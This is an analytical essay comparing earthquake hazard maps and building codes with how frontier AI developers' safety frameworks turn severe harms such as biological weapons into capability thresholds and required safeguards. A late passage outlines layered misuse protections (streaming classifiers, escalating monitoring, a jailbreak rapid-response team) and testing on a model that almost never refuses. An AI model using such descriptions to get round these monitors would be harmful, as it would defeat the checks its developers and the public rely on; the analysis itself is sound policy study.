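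In *Probabilities and Fallacies*, Iervolino (2013) used a magnitude 6.0 earthquake in Emilia, in northern Italy, to argue that individual earthquakes cannot validate a hazard map. A 475-year map shows the shaking that each site should exceed once every 475 years on average, so stronger shaking will sometimes occur, most likely near the epicentre of a large earthquake. *Insights into earthquake hazard map performance from shaking history simulations* (Vanneste, Stein and colleagues, 2018) found that a single earthquake exceeds the map at more sites in quiet regions. In its simulations, a magnitude 6 earthquake produced shaking above a correct 500-year map at about 12% of sites in an area with as few earthquakes as north-west Europe, compared with 0.24% in an area as active as California.

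Iervolino's argument is strong for Emilia but weaker for Tohoku, because the Japanese map gave the shaking such a low probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer has 90% confidence in one map and 10% in a rival. If the first map gives some level of shaking a 10% chance and the rival gives it 30%, then after the shaking occurs, the engineer's confidence in the first map falls only to 75%. If the maps instead give 0.1% and 3%, it falls to 23%.

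That calculation assumes that the engineer chose the site before the earthquake. Anyone who searches the world afterwards for a hazard map's worst failure will find very improbable shaking somewhere, even if every map is correct. Stein and colleagues admit that one piece of their own evidence has this problem. They compared large earthquakes since 1999 with a global hazard map, which left out all the places where little had happened.

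The committee's model assumed that the trench segments would not break together, but five of them did in the Tohoku earthquake. That single event is enough to refute the assumption, so the statistics matter less here. It discredits the limit that the committee put into the method, but not the method itself, which would have allowed a magnitude 9 earthquake if somebody had included one.

Some critics still reject probabilistic hazard analysis altogether, including Mulargia, Philip Stark and Geller (2017). Stein says in Northwestern University's *Do earthquake hazard maps predict higher shaking than actually occurred?* (2024) that he suspected serious problems with hazard maps when his group began testing them ten years earlier, but that there now seems to be "no fundamental problem with them". He still expects some maps to be wrong where the earthquake record is short.

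### What a fair test needs

A fair test of a hazard map covers many sites over a long time, including those where nothing happened. The expected share of sites where shaking exceeds the mapped level at least once equals the chance of at least one exceedance at a single site. For a 500-year map, that is about 10% of sites after 50 years and 63% after 500.

The actual share can be far from these figures even if the map is perfect, because one large earthquake can shake many sites at once. Vanneste and colleagues simulated 10,000 histories of shaking and compared them with maps based on the same assumptions. In the quiet region, the average share after 50 years was the expected 10%, but individual histories ranged from almost none of the sites to 90% of them. With 50 years of data, a test of a 500-year map there could fail to detect an underestimate of 93%. In the active region, it could fail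 to detect an underestimate of about 20% or an overestimate of about 30%.

Modern instruments have operated for roughly fifty years. Iervolino and colleagues used records from 143 Italian stations between 1973 and 2019 to test three official hazard models, but the records could hardly distinguish them. At L'Aquila, two maps for the same return period can differ by more than 35%, and the choice between them has delayed a new Italian map. In *Verification of the Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Maps for Japan*, Koketsu and Kondo found only a very weak correlation between maps and observed shaking over 30 years, and a better one over 100 years.

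Historical reports of damage cover more time. Salditch, Gallahue and colleagues (2024), in *Why do seismic hazard models worldwide appear to overpredict historical intensity observations?*, compiled comparisons for five countries:

| Region | Years of records | Return period of the map | Expected share of sites above the map | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 162 | 475 years | 29% | 6% |
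| Japan | 510 | 475 years | 66% | 27% |
| Nepal | 379 | 475 years | 55% | 7% |
| France | 507 | 475 years | 66% | 34% |
| Italy | 1,008 | 2,500 years | 33% | 3% |

In every case the maps seemed to predict too much shaking, although the disasters had suggested they predicted too little. Most of the discrepancy seems to come from how the maps are compared with historical reports. The maps give acceleration, while the reports describe effects such as fallen chimneys, so researchers must convert one into the other. The usual equations work well for typical shaking but overstate the effects of unusually strong shaking, which matters most for these maps. Correcting the equations reduced the gap in California by 40 to 70%. Salditch and colleagues expect a similar improvement elsewhere but have not yet shown it.

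The result also depends on how one measures success. The share of sites above the mapped level does not show whether they are the right sites. Stein and colleagues proposed a second measure, the average squared error:

E = Σ(xᵢ − mᵢ)² / N

Here xᵢ is the strongest shaking observed at site i, mᵢ is the mapped shaking and N is the number of sites. A tester compares E for the real map with E for a deliberately simple one, such as a map with the same hazard everywhere. Brooks, Stein and Spencer (2016) made this comparison using 510 years of Japanese records in *Comparing the Performance of Japan's Earthquake Hazard Maps to Uniform and Randomized Maps*. Uniform maps and maps with shuffled values both beat the official ones when judged by the share of sites where shaking exceeded the mapped level, but the official maps did better on squared error. Stein and colleagues therefore want mapmakers to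 name the measure when they publish a map, before anyone knows which measure will favor it.

A national average can also hide a large local error. Japan's maps appear to overstate shaking for the country as a whole, but they badly understated it at Tohoku.

### Raising the hazard after a disaster

Officials often raise their estimate of a place's earthquake hazard only after an earthquake has destroyed it. In Haiti, for example, a 2001 map showed low hazard on the fault that produced the magnitude 7.1 earthquake of 2010, because the mapmakers relied on recent earthquakes. GPS measurements and the fault's longer history implied a much higher hazard. Stein and colleagues compare another map, from 1999, with one made after the disaster, which shows four times as much hazard on the same fault.

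They liken this to a marksman who shoots at a barn and then draws targets around the holes. The new map will match the earthquake that prompted it, but this is no evidence that it will predict the next one. The revision may be justified, since an earthquake shows what a fault can do, but it is a mistake to revise the map for that fault alone. If mapmakers in Haiti were wrong to neglect GPS data, then other faults with the same kind of neglected evidence need attention before they rupture. Japan could have drawn a similar lesson from the Sumatra earthquake, more than six years before Tohoku.

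Even when planners accept that a larger tsunami is possible, walls against the largest ones would cost too much. Towns facing the Nankai Trough, in south-west Japan, have been warned of a possible 20-metre tsunami. Nobody can estimate its probability beyond saying that it is rare, perhaps once in a thousand years. On the Tohoku coast, the government planned new walls of about 12 metres, enough for tsunamis expected every 200 to 300 years, and relied on land-use planning, warnings and evacuation for anything larger.

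### A wrong rate and a wrong maximum

A short record can lead people to underestimate the largest possible earthquake or overestimate how often large ones occur. Stein and colleagues describe a simulation of 10,000 earthquake histories, each half as long as the average interval between earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more. In 46% of the histories no such earthquake occurred, so anyone relying on the record would set the maximum magnitude too low. In 52% exactly one occurred, which made these earthquakes look twice as frequent as they were. No record could give the right rate, because the true average was half an earthquake per record and a record can only contain a whole number. With histories twice as long as the average interval, the estimated rate was still too low in about 20% of cases and too high in another 20%.

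The main error at Wenchuan was in the estimated rate of large earthquakes. Geologists knew about the fault, and it had stored enough strain for a magnitude 8 earthquake, but mapmakers treated large earthquakes there as too rare to matter. Designing for a scenario earthquake on that fault would have required much stronger buildings, without anyone having to determine how often such earthquakes occur.

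Before the Tohoku earthquake, the experts who would have chosen a scenario underestimated the maximum magnitude, believing that the trench could not produce a magnitude 9. A scenario rule would therefore have failed there, as it did at Fukushima. A more accurate estimate of how often magnitude 7.5 earthquakes occur would not have helped either.

Scenarios would have been harder to set for Tangshan and Christchurch, because nobody had identified a dangerous fault there. For such sites, California's dam regulator uses a minimum magnitude of 6¼, almost exactly the size of the Christchurch aftershock. But even the highest minimum acceleration it pairs with that magnitude is only a little over half of what the city centre experienced.

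## Buildings that failed although a requirement applied

An adequate design level protects only the buildings that meet it, and only against the kinds of damage that the code's drafters foresaw. Some buildings that officials had correctly identified as needing protection still failed because the required measure did not work or covered too little. Others failed because the rule exempted older buildings or nobody enforced it. These failures can undermine a consequence trigger and a probability-weighted rule equally, because both determine only what needs protection.

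### Steel frames that cracked at the welds

American codes require less strength from frames that can bend without breaking, and engineers considered welded steel frames among the best at this. Reis and Bonowitz report in *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* that many engineers thought these frames essentially invulnerable to earthquakes.

That belief depended on the joints between beams and columns. In strong shaking, the steel near the end of each beam was supposed to yield and absorb energy. Engineers expected the standard joint to allow a permanent rotation of 0.015 to 0.02 radians, or about one degree, without significant loss of strength. When the Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994, many joints cracked instead. The cracks usually started at the weld between the beam's lower flange and the column. Some opened before the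 steel began to yield, and some of the damaged buildings had experienced less than their design shaking.

The weld was where the stress was greatest and the joint weakest. Welders often worked sitting on top of the beam and had to interrupt each pass in the middle, which left defects. A steel bar left beneath the weld hid those defects from inspectors. From the mid-1960s, builders had also used a faster welding process whose weld metal cracked easily. To save labour, designers had moved to fewer and larger beams, which put more strain on each joint.

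Laboratory tests had given some warning. Over 25 years they produced excellent results but also a pattern of fractures. In one group of tests on large beams in the early 1990s, nearly 80% failed at the lower weld. The Uniform Building Code, then the main code in the western states, had classed the joint as "prequalified", which meant designers could use it without testing, even at sizes nobody had tested.

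Fireproofing and wall finishes hid most of the cracks, so the first people to find them were welders working on unfinished buildings. Reis and Bonowitz give results for 155 buildings with enough inspected joints to be informative:

| Share of inspected joints with damage | Buildings |
|---|---|
| None | 65 |
| Up to 5% | 18 |
| Over 5% to 10% | 19 |
| Over 10% to 20% | 29 |
| Over 20% to 50% | 21 |
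| Over 50% | 3 |

No welded steel frame collapsed in the Northridge earthquake, and nobody died because of the cracked joints. Early reports greatly overstated the damage, partly because about two-thirds of what inspectors first recorded as damage consisted of flaws now thought to predate the earthquake. Strictly speaking, the frames met the code's requirement, which was to avoid collapse. But few of them stood where the shaking was strongest, so the earthquake did not fully test how much strength the cracked joints had left.

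Los Angeles suspended use of the standard joint in August 1994. In September the publisher of the Uniform Building Code replaced it with a requirement for cyclic tests, in which a laboratory bends a sample joint back and forth. Designers eventually had to provide two or three successful tests that matched their design. Reis and Bonowitz object that this ignored reliability. If one in five joints of a given design would fracture, two tests would both succeed 64% of the time, and three would all succeed 51% of the time.

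### A hospital that stood but lost its water pipes

In February 1971, the San Fernando earthquake destroyed much of the main building at Olive View, a month-old hospital with 888 beds in Sylmar, north of Los Angeles (Los Angeles Times, *Olive View Marks Rebuilding Anniversary*). Three people died there. The hospital's designers had followed the 1965 Los Angeles code, which lacked many of the protections added by 1973 (FEMA, *Critical Facility Seismic Mitigation*).

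California responded with the Hospital Seismic Safety Act of 1972, which required new hospitals to stay standing in an earthquake and still be able to treat patients afterward. The state checks their design and construction much as it does for schools under the Field Act.

The new Olive View opened in 1987 with 377 beds. Its structure performed well in the Northridge earthquake, and FEMA puts the total damage at $6.6 million, or 11% of the replacement cost. But staff evacuated patients because of water damage inside the building. The Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Staffers Recall Terror of Sylmar Quake* calls the water damage minor but reports a closure, while another FEMA account says the hospital remained operational. Even if some services continued, a hospital that has to evacuate its patients has lost much of what the 1972 law was meant to preserve.

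Other new hospitals had similar damage. *Seismic Safety in California Hospitals* (Tokas, 2019) gives figures for 23 hospital sites where inspectors had restricted or closed at least one building. Of the 31 buildings that came under the 1972 Act, only one had enough structural damage for inspectors to restrict its use, but seven had major nonstructural damage, which includes damage to pipes, ceilings and equipment.

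A hospital needs its structure, water and power to work after an earthquake. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has an independent 90% chance of surviving. The hospital then has a 73% chance of keeping all three. Raising the structure's chance to 99% increases that only to 80%, because the water and power are still as vulnerable. Los Angeles County Public Works describes California's standard for 2030 as also requiring uninterrupted utilities, with 72 hours of drinking water, emergency fuel and waste storage.

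### Older buildings that the rules left out

New requirements usually apply only to new construction, and the most dangerous buildings are often old. Reis and Bonowitz note that unreinforced masonry and brittle concrete buildings both performed poorly in the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake near San Francisco. Unreinforced masonry is brick or stone without steel to hold it together. Brittle concrete buildings have too little steel in the right places, so their columns can shatter instead of bending.

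Los Angeles eventually required the owners of thousands of masonry buildings to strengthen them, and the cost fell as contractors gained experience. According to Tokas, Los Angeles and San Francisco have since made other strengthening programmes compulsory, after voluntary ones achieved less.

Hospitals show how long such a correction can take. The 1972 Act did not apply to existing hospital buildings, because legislators expected owners to replace them in time. More than twenty years later many were still in use. At the 23 sites in Tokas's figures, inspectors closed 12 of the 51 older buildings after the Northridge earthquake. A bill to deal with them reached the California Senate within five weeks. It set one deadline for buildings at significant risk of collapse and a later one for hospitals to be able to keep operating. Legislators have extended both:

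| Year of law | What hospitals had to do, or were allowed |
|---|---|
| 1994 | Strengthen or stop using the buildings most likely to collapse by 2008; be able to keep operating after an earthquake by 2030 |
| 2007 | Delay the first step, by then due in 2013, until 2020 if they lacked money and agreed to replace the building |
| 2011 | Delay the first step by up to seven years beyond 2013, case by case |
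| 2018 | Delay the first step again, until July 2022 for most plans or January 2025 for a rebuild |
| 2024 | Delay the 2030 step by up to three years, for small, rural or financially distressed hospitals |

The first step is nearly complete. HCAI, the state agency in charge, reports that more than 95% of acute care hospitals meet the collapse standard. In *2030 Seismic Requirements*, the California Hospital Association expected all of them to meet it by mid-2026.

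Hospitals are much further behind on the second step. In 2024, 674 buildings at 251 of the state's 410 hospitals did not meet the 2030 standard, according to Building Design+Construction's *Calif. governor signs limited extension to hospital seismic retrofit mandate* (2024). A RAND study cited in KFF Health News' *California Hospitals Scramble on Earthquake Retrofits as State Limits Extensions* put the average retrofit at more than $92 million per building. At that price, retrofitting all 674 would cost about $62 billion. Hospitals that wanted more time had to apply by 1 January 2026, according to HCAI's *Policy Intent Notice 80*. In September 2026, the health care district on the Mendocino coast was considering a credit line for a $20 million retrofit and still waiting for a building permit, according to The Mendocino Voice's *Hospital seismic retrofit estimated at $20 million, district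 weighs credit line* (2026).

A reasonable argument for extensions is that a hospital that closes for lack of money treats nobody after an earthquake. KFF Health News cites Alameda, an island city where an earthquake could shut the tunnels and bridges, leaving residents dependent on the local hospital. But delay also adds risk. If a damaging earthquake has a 1% chance of striking a hospital each year (an invented figure), moving the hospital's deadline from 2008 to 2025 adds a 16% chance that one strikes before the work is done.

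From 2005, the agency partly dealt with this by using a FEMA computer model, HAZUS, to estimate risk and rank the buildings in the most dangerous class, so that hospitals could strengthen the riskiest first. The severity of a hospital's failure was reason enough to require work on all these buildings, but the agency needed risk estimates to rank them.

### Turkey in 2023

On 6 February 2023, earthquakes of magnitude 7.8 and about 7.6 struck southern Turkey nine hours apart. They killed more than 50,000 people and brought down about 40,000 buildings, according to Gurbuz and Cengiz in *Structural damages during the February 06, 2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquakes in Turkey*.

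Turkey had modern requirements by then, but enforcement was weaker. A much improved earthquake code took effect in 1998, and a law on building inspection followed in 2001. It covered only 19 provinces at first and reached the whole country in 2011. Until 2019, contractors could choose the companies that inspected their work, according to Ilki (2024).

The government also repeatedly legalised buildings that broke the rules. An amnesty in 2018 forgave faults in millions of them (Samson and Yackley, *Erdoğan under fire as shoddy Turkish building standards exposed by earthquake*). The Trend Garden Residence, a seven-floor apartment building in Malatya, was registered under the amnesty after its owners had remodelled it extensively without the necessary permits. It collapsed in the earthquake and killed 29 people (Gauthier-Villars and Thomas, 2023, *Before fatal collapse, Turkish building had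 skirted code thanks to Erdogan policy*). President Erdoğan said in March 2023 that Turkey could no longer consider such amnesties (Duvar English, *Erdoğan expresses regret over zoning amnesties after collapsed buildings*).

Poor construction explains only part of the damage, because in some places the shaking exceeded what the code required buildings to withstand. Turkish designers use the shaking expected on average once in 475 years for ordinary buildings, which should also avoid collapse in the stronger shaking expected once in 2,475 years. In Antakya, on soft ground beside a river, the recorded motion exceeded even the stronger level for structures that sway with a period of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *Post-Disaster Observations of the Kahramanmaras Turkiye Earthquake Sequence*. *Turkish earthquake death tolls* adds that no hazard model had included the combination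 of fault segments that broke, and that models of earthquake losses had widely underestimated how many buildings violated the code.

In *2023 Kahramanmaraş Earthquake Doublet*, Öncü, Varolgüneş and colleagues (2026) inspected concrete buildings in eleven cities and found both causes. The older buildings had weak concrete, poorly placed steel and open ground floors that gave way. The newer ones more often had too few or badly placed shear walls, which are solid walls that resist sideways force. Some differed from their approved designs, and site supervision was poor.

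Some newer buildings may have been too flexible as designed. Donmez, Dowgala and colleagues surveyed 242 concrete buildings less than 15 years old and compared the area of their walls and columns with their floor area. They concluded that excessive drift, the sideways movement of one floor relative to the next, was a primary cause of the damage. Better inspection would not have prevented this damage where the approved drawings allowed too much movement.

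None of these studies gives separate percentages for damage from excessive shaking and damage from poor construction. Öncü and colleagues describe their evidence as qualitative, with no full count of damaged buildings and no tests of materials. It is well established that both causes contributed, but any precise split would be a guess.

There may be no well-defined way to split responsibility between bad workmanship and shaking above the design level. Suppose a properly built apartment block can survive 1.5 times its design shaking, and bad workmanship reduces that to 1.1 times. If an earthquake reaches 1.3 times the design level, the block collapses. It would have survived with good workmanship or in an earthquake at the design level. Each cause is therefore responsible for the whole collapse, and across many such buildings the two shares would add up to more than 100%.

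The effect of the amnesties is even harder to isolate. The buildings were already faulty when their owners registered them, so an amnesty did harm by removing the pressure to repair or demolish them. To measure that harm, researchers would need to compare registered buildings with similar unregistered ones that shook equally hard.

Weak enforcement of the modern code can explain only some of the collapses. In Kahramanmaraş, about 97% of the collapsed buildings predated the 1997 update, according to a study cited by Temblor, an earthquake news site. Those buildings never had to meet the modern code, although many may have broken the older one. If the remaining 3% is typical of the whole region, about 1,200 of the 40,000 collapsed buildings were newer. Measured by the number of buildings, the larger failure was that Turkey had left so many old ones standing without strengthening them.

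### How newer buildings performed in the same earthquakes

The 97% share of older buildings among those that collapsed is evidence that newer codes help, but only if older buildings made up a smaller share of all buildings. *Revealing risk preferences* (2024) cites an estimate that 52% of homes in the affected provinces dated from after 2001. If the same was true of all buildings, an older building was about 35 times as likely to collapse as a newer one.

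That ratio is probably too high. New apartment blocks tend to contain more homes than old houses do, so newer buildings probably made up less than 52% of all buildings. If they made up only 25%, the ratio falls to about 11, which is still very large. Some of the difference may come from better materials, such as factory-mixed concrete, which became common at about the same time as the new code. Turkish schools also did comparatively well. Temblor reports that about 5% of them collapsed or suffered moderate to severe damage, whereas 55% of all buildings in Kahramanmaraş collapsed or had some damage.

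The Californian hospitals allow a closer comparison, because Tokas's figures cover old and new buildings at the same group of sites:

| Damage in the Northridge earthquake | Built before the 1972 Act took effect (51 buildings) | Built after (31 buildings) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed because of structural damage | 24% | 0% |
| Use restricted because of structural damage | 33% | 3% |
| Major nonstructural damage | 61% | 23% |

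If age had made no difference, the chance that all 12 closed buildings would be among the older ones would be about one in 500. The true chance is somewhat higher, because neighbouring buildings shake together and tend to fail together. The Act introduced both stricter design rules and stricter inspection, so their effects cannot be separated using these figures. Structural damage serious enough to restrict or close a building was 94% less common in the newer group, and major nonstructural damage was 63% less common.

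## How AI developers turn severe harms into required safeguards

California writes the earthquake requirements for its hospitals and checks that builders meet them, but frontier AI developers mostly write their own requirements, in documents they call safety frameworks or scaling policies. METR, which evaluates AI models, proposed such documents in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish these documents, according to Anthropic (2026), but the developers still choose most of the thresholds and safeguards.

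The frameworks follow roughly the same steps to get from a feared harm to a required safeguard. A company defines severe harm, works out how a model could contribute to it and identifies the ability the model would need. It then tests for that ability, selects safeguards and decides whether to go ahead. Biological weapons are a good example because the frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all cover them.

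### How much harm counts as severe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In May, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), to explain how it complies with that Act and with the European Union's code of practice. This document sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

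The Christchurch earthquake of 2011, which killed 185 people, would exceed California's floor but fall far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's own definition. The Tohoku disaster would exceed both. The two floors also imply different dollar amounts per death. California's equates 50 deaths with $1 billion, or $20 million per death, while OpenAI's higher floor works out to roughly $100 million per death.

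Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks, such as existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, but sets no general numerical threshold for severity. For new kinds of biological weapon, its benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Anthropic addresses California's lower severity threshold in separate compliance documents.

A floor on harm doesn't account for probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that two models could each help someone carry out an attack that kills 5,000 people. One model raises the yearly chance of such an attack by one in ten and the other by one in a million. The attack meets OpenAI's floor in both cases, although the first model adds 500 expected deaths a year and the second adds 0.005. A floor can also miss frequent, smaller incidents. If a model contributed to one incident a week that killed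 40 people, more than 2,000 people would die in a year without any incident reaching California's floor.

### From the harm to a scenario

Like a consequence class in a building code, a severity floor identifies failures that deserve special treatment regardless of their probability. However, an AI developer has to imagine a failure before classifying it, whereas an engineer can classify a hospital by its purpose.

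OpenAI applies five criteria before it tracks a type of risk closely. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and tests must be able to measure the relevant ability. The harm must be severe and "net new", meaning that the same people could not have caused it, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy once it begins. A biological attack by people with little training meets all five criteria. OpenAI's lower biological threshold is based on a scenario in which terrorist groups or individuals, rather than states, use a model to make an agent that specialists already know how to make.

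Google DeepMind also works from scenarios. According to version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm. It then sets each threshold, called a critical capability level, at the minimum abilities a model would need to follow such a path.

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced the company's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* in April. The framework takes what Meta calls an "outcomes-led" approach, which starts by defining catastrophic outcomes in three areas: cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control. In the previous version, Meta worked backwards from each outcome to the attackers who might want it and the abilities they would lack. A threshold then depended on how far a model would "uniquely enable" the attack.

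### From the scenario to a capability threshold

OpenAI has two thresholds for biological weapons, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it gives novices, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a regulated or new biological agent without human intervention once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI thinks a new agent as deadly and as easily transmitted as the worst on the US government's list could kill millions.

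Anthropic also sets separate thresholds for known and new weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The second concerns whether a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhD graduates could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. The company reworded the second threshold in May 2026 to match this scenario more closely.

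How much a model appears to help an attacker depends on the baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's second threshold uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps the baseline from moving as models improve. If each new model raised a novice's chance of success by 30% over the previous one, the chance would be nearly five times as high after six models, but a company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never see a significant increase. The baseline could also move under Meta's older test of whether a model "uniquely" enables an attack, because a model stops being unique as soon as somebody else releases a similar one.

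### Testing for the capability

OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea and acquiring materials to release, and include troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI runs them on a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the strongest settings and best supporting software it has. It does not count refusals as protection at this stage because an attacker might get around them. Engineers likewise classify a tank of radioactive liquid as if the room's filters did not work. In both fields, the harm that could occur without safeguards determines how much protection is necessary.

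OpenAI treats even these results as a lower bound, because people will keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release. It first runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that indicates that the model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of company leaders. The panel can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts, and then makes an overall judgement, so no score triggers the safeguards by itself.

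Anthropic once named some of its tests in advance too. In October 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to show that a model is sufficiently far from a threshold, because fixed tests could miss new risks or trigger a warning too early. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

### The safeguards that follow

At the High threshold, OpenAI requires security that makes the model hard to steal and safeguards against misuse. For each way the harm could occur, its staff identify a safeguard, a way to measure how well it works, and a standard it must meet. They can argue that malicious users will not be able to get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will catch those users before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people will have access.

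Anthropic's equivalent is a set of protections called ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. The company's plans for it, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, had four layers against misuse:

- Access controls decide who may use the model with weaker restrictions, such as vetted safety researchers.
- Classifiers, which are separate AI models, check each question and answer. They update their verdict while the model is still writing, so they can stop a dangerous answer partway through.
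- Slower monitoring looks at the conversations again. A cheap model can scan them all and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one.
- A rapid-response team deals with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's restrictions. The team retrains the classifiers on each new one.

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve these protections, with classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used. For a model that could help create new weapons, it promises protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses, chosen to cover "the most likely vectors".

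### The decision, and whether it binds development

OpenAI's panel can recommend release, ask for more evidence or find the safeguards inadequate. The company's leadership can overrule the panel, and a board committee oversees the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough and how it affects the company's plans. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. This comparison applies a probability-weighted rule without numerical estimates.

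The rules take effect at different stages of development and release. At High, OpenAI must secure a model while developing it but needs safeguards against misuse only before external release. At Critical, it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic used to commit not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Version 3.4 of its policy contains no such general promise. Anthropic says it may pause whenever it sees fit, and it promises delays in some situations that depend on its competitors. Its biological requirements concern people who use its products or steal its models, so they mainly affect release and security.

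When Google DeepMind (2025) introduced version 3.0 of its framework, it explained that it reviews a safety case before releasing a model externally if the model has reached a relevant threshold. For models that could greatly accelerate AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use. The current version, 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), came out in April and adds "tracked" capability levels in some areas. The company says it applies protections before a model reaches a critical level. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, notes that the security levels attached to each threshold are recommendations.

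| Company and version | Trigger for biological weapons | What follows | When the rule binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Significant help to people with basic training; for new weapons, a substitute for scarce specialists | ASL-3 protections, over more uses at the second threshold | Mainly release and security; no automatic halt to development |
| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | High: novices can create known threats. Critical: experts can create new ones, or the model needs no human | High: security and misuse safeguards. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | High: security during development, the rest before release. Critical: development |
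| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | The minimum abilities needed for a foreseeable path to severe harm | Protections against misuse and a recommended security level | External launch; also large-scale internal use for models that accelerate AI research |
| Meta, 2 (April 2026) | Thresholds based on catastrophic outcomes | A process for measuring and managing the risk | Decisions about both development and deployment |

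OpenAI's row may soon be out of date. In August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. Two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed the company's model Astra at the Critical threshold for cybersecurity under the existing version, which was apparently still current in early December. A rule that halts development "until we have specified" safeguards is easy to adopt while Critical models are years away, but it becomes hard to follow once one exists, and the company bound by the rule can also rewrite it.

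The rewritten framework will probably apply earlier in development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, already sets separate measures for research, staff use and external release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage.

### Where likelihood enters without a number

Developers can follow this chain without estimating the probability of a biological attack, but they still make judgements about probability, starting with which scenarios to consider. If severity alone decided, nuclear weapons would be near the top of any list. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks out of the group it tracks most closely and into a research category. One reason was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development without access to classified information. Another was that a bomb maker needs fissile material and specialised equipment, which are hard to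 get. That difficulty matters only because it makes a bomb less likely, since it wouldn't reduce the damage a bomb would do.

Likelihood also enters the thresholds through the assumed attacker. Suppose, with invented figures, that one person in ten million would attempt a biological attack in a given year if able to. If 30,000 people have the skills, the expected number of attempts is 0.003 a year. If a model gives the same ability to 30 million people with a basic technical education, the expected number rises to three a year. The weapon is no worse, so a threshold for help to novices is largely a threshold for likelihood. OpenAI describes the danger at its High threshold in similar terms, as a significantly increased "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known agents. Only its Critical threshold involves a new and more severe kind of harm.

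Anthropic made a similar judgement in May 2025, when it decided that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, meaning employees with the skill to steal a model. The biological scenario at this level involves large numbers of people getting unrestricted access, and Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. It added that too few employees could carry out a theft to affect the risk significantly. This may well be right, but the argument depends on relative probabilities, and Anthropic gave no figures for an outsider to dispute.

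The developers' policies also rely on imprecise adjectives and adverbs. OpenAI refers to "meaningful" help and to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. At Anthropic's first biological threshold, a developer should show that people will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. That phrase could refer to a ratio or a difference between probabilities, and the two can give opposite answers. If a model doubles the yearly probability of an attack that would kill a million people from one in a million to two in a million, it adds one expected death a year. If it doubles the probability from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, it adds 100. Two careful reviewers could disagree about whether either increase is significant.

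OpenAI is more open about this in its governance framework, where it states that it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from biological and similar weapons and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But it sets no limit on the probability, so the framework still has no risk threshold.

### From lists of controls to arguments for safety

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, assigned a safety level to each range of capability, and each level had its own required safeguards. The company described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined because it did not know what more capable models would need. It hoped to define those levels later.

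Anthropic's October 2024 plans for ASL-3 are an example of a detailed list of safeguards. Besides the four layers against misuse, they name 17 kinds of security measure, including an inventory of all software in use, decoy copies of models to catch intruders, and searches of the premises for surveillance equipment. The plans were not binding, but they were specific enough to give readers a definite idea of what Anthropic meant to do.

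In February 2026 Anthropic stopped writing lists of required safeguards for future models, having found such lists "overly rigid". Its policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make at each threshold, without prescribing particular safeguards. For known biological weapons, the developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using its products or stealing its model. Anthropic expects this to require restrictions that are hard to jailbreak and precautions against opportunistic theft. For new biological weapons, the same argument has to hold for well-funded and well-staffed attackers.

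Anthropic gave two further reasons for the rewrite. Its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected, and when models came close to a threshold, no test could settle whether they had crossed it. It also doubted that one company could meet the highest levels alone. The research organisation RAND ranks security for AI models on a scale up to 5, and considers the top level, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have made its own higher levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

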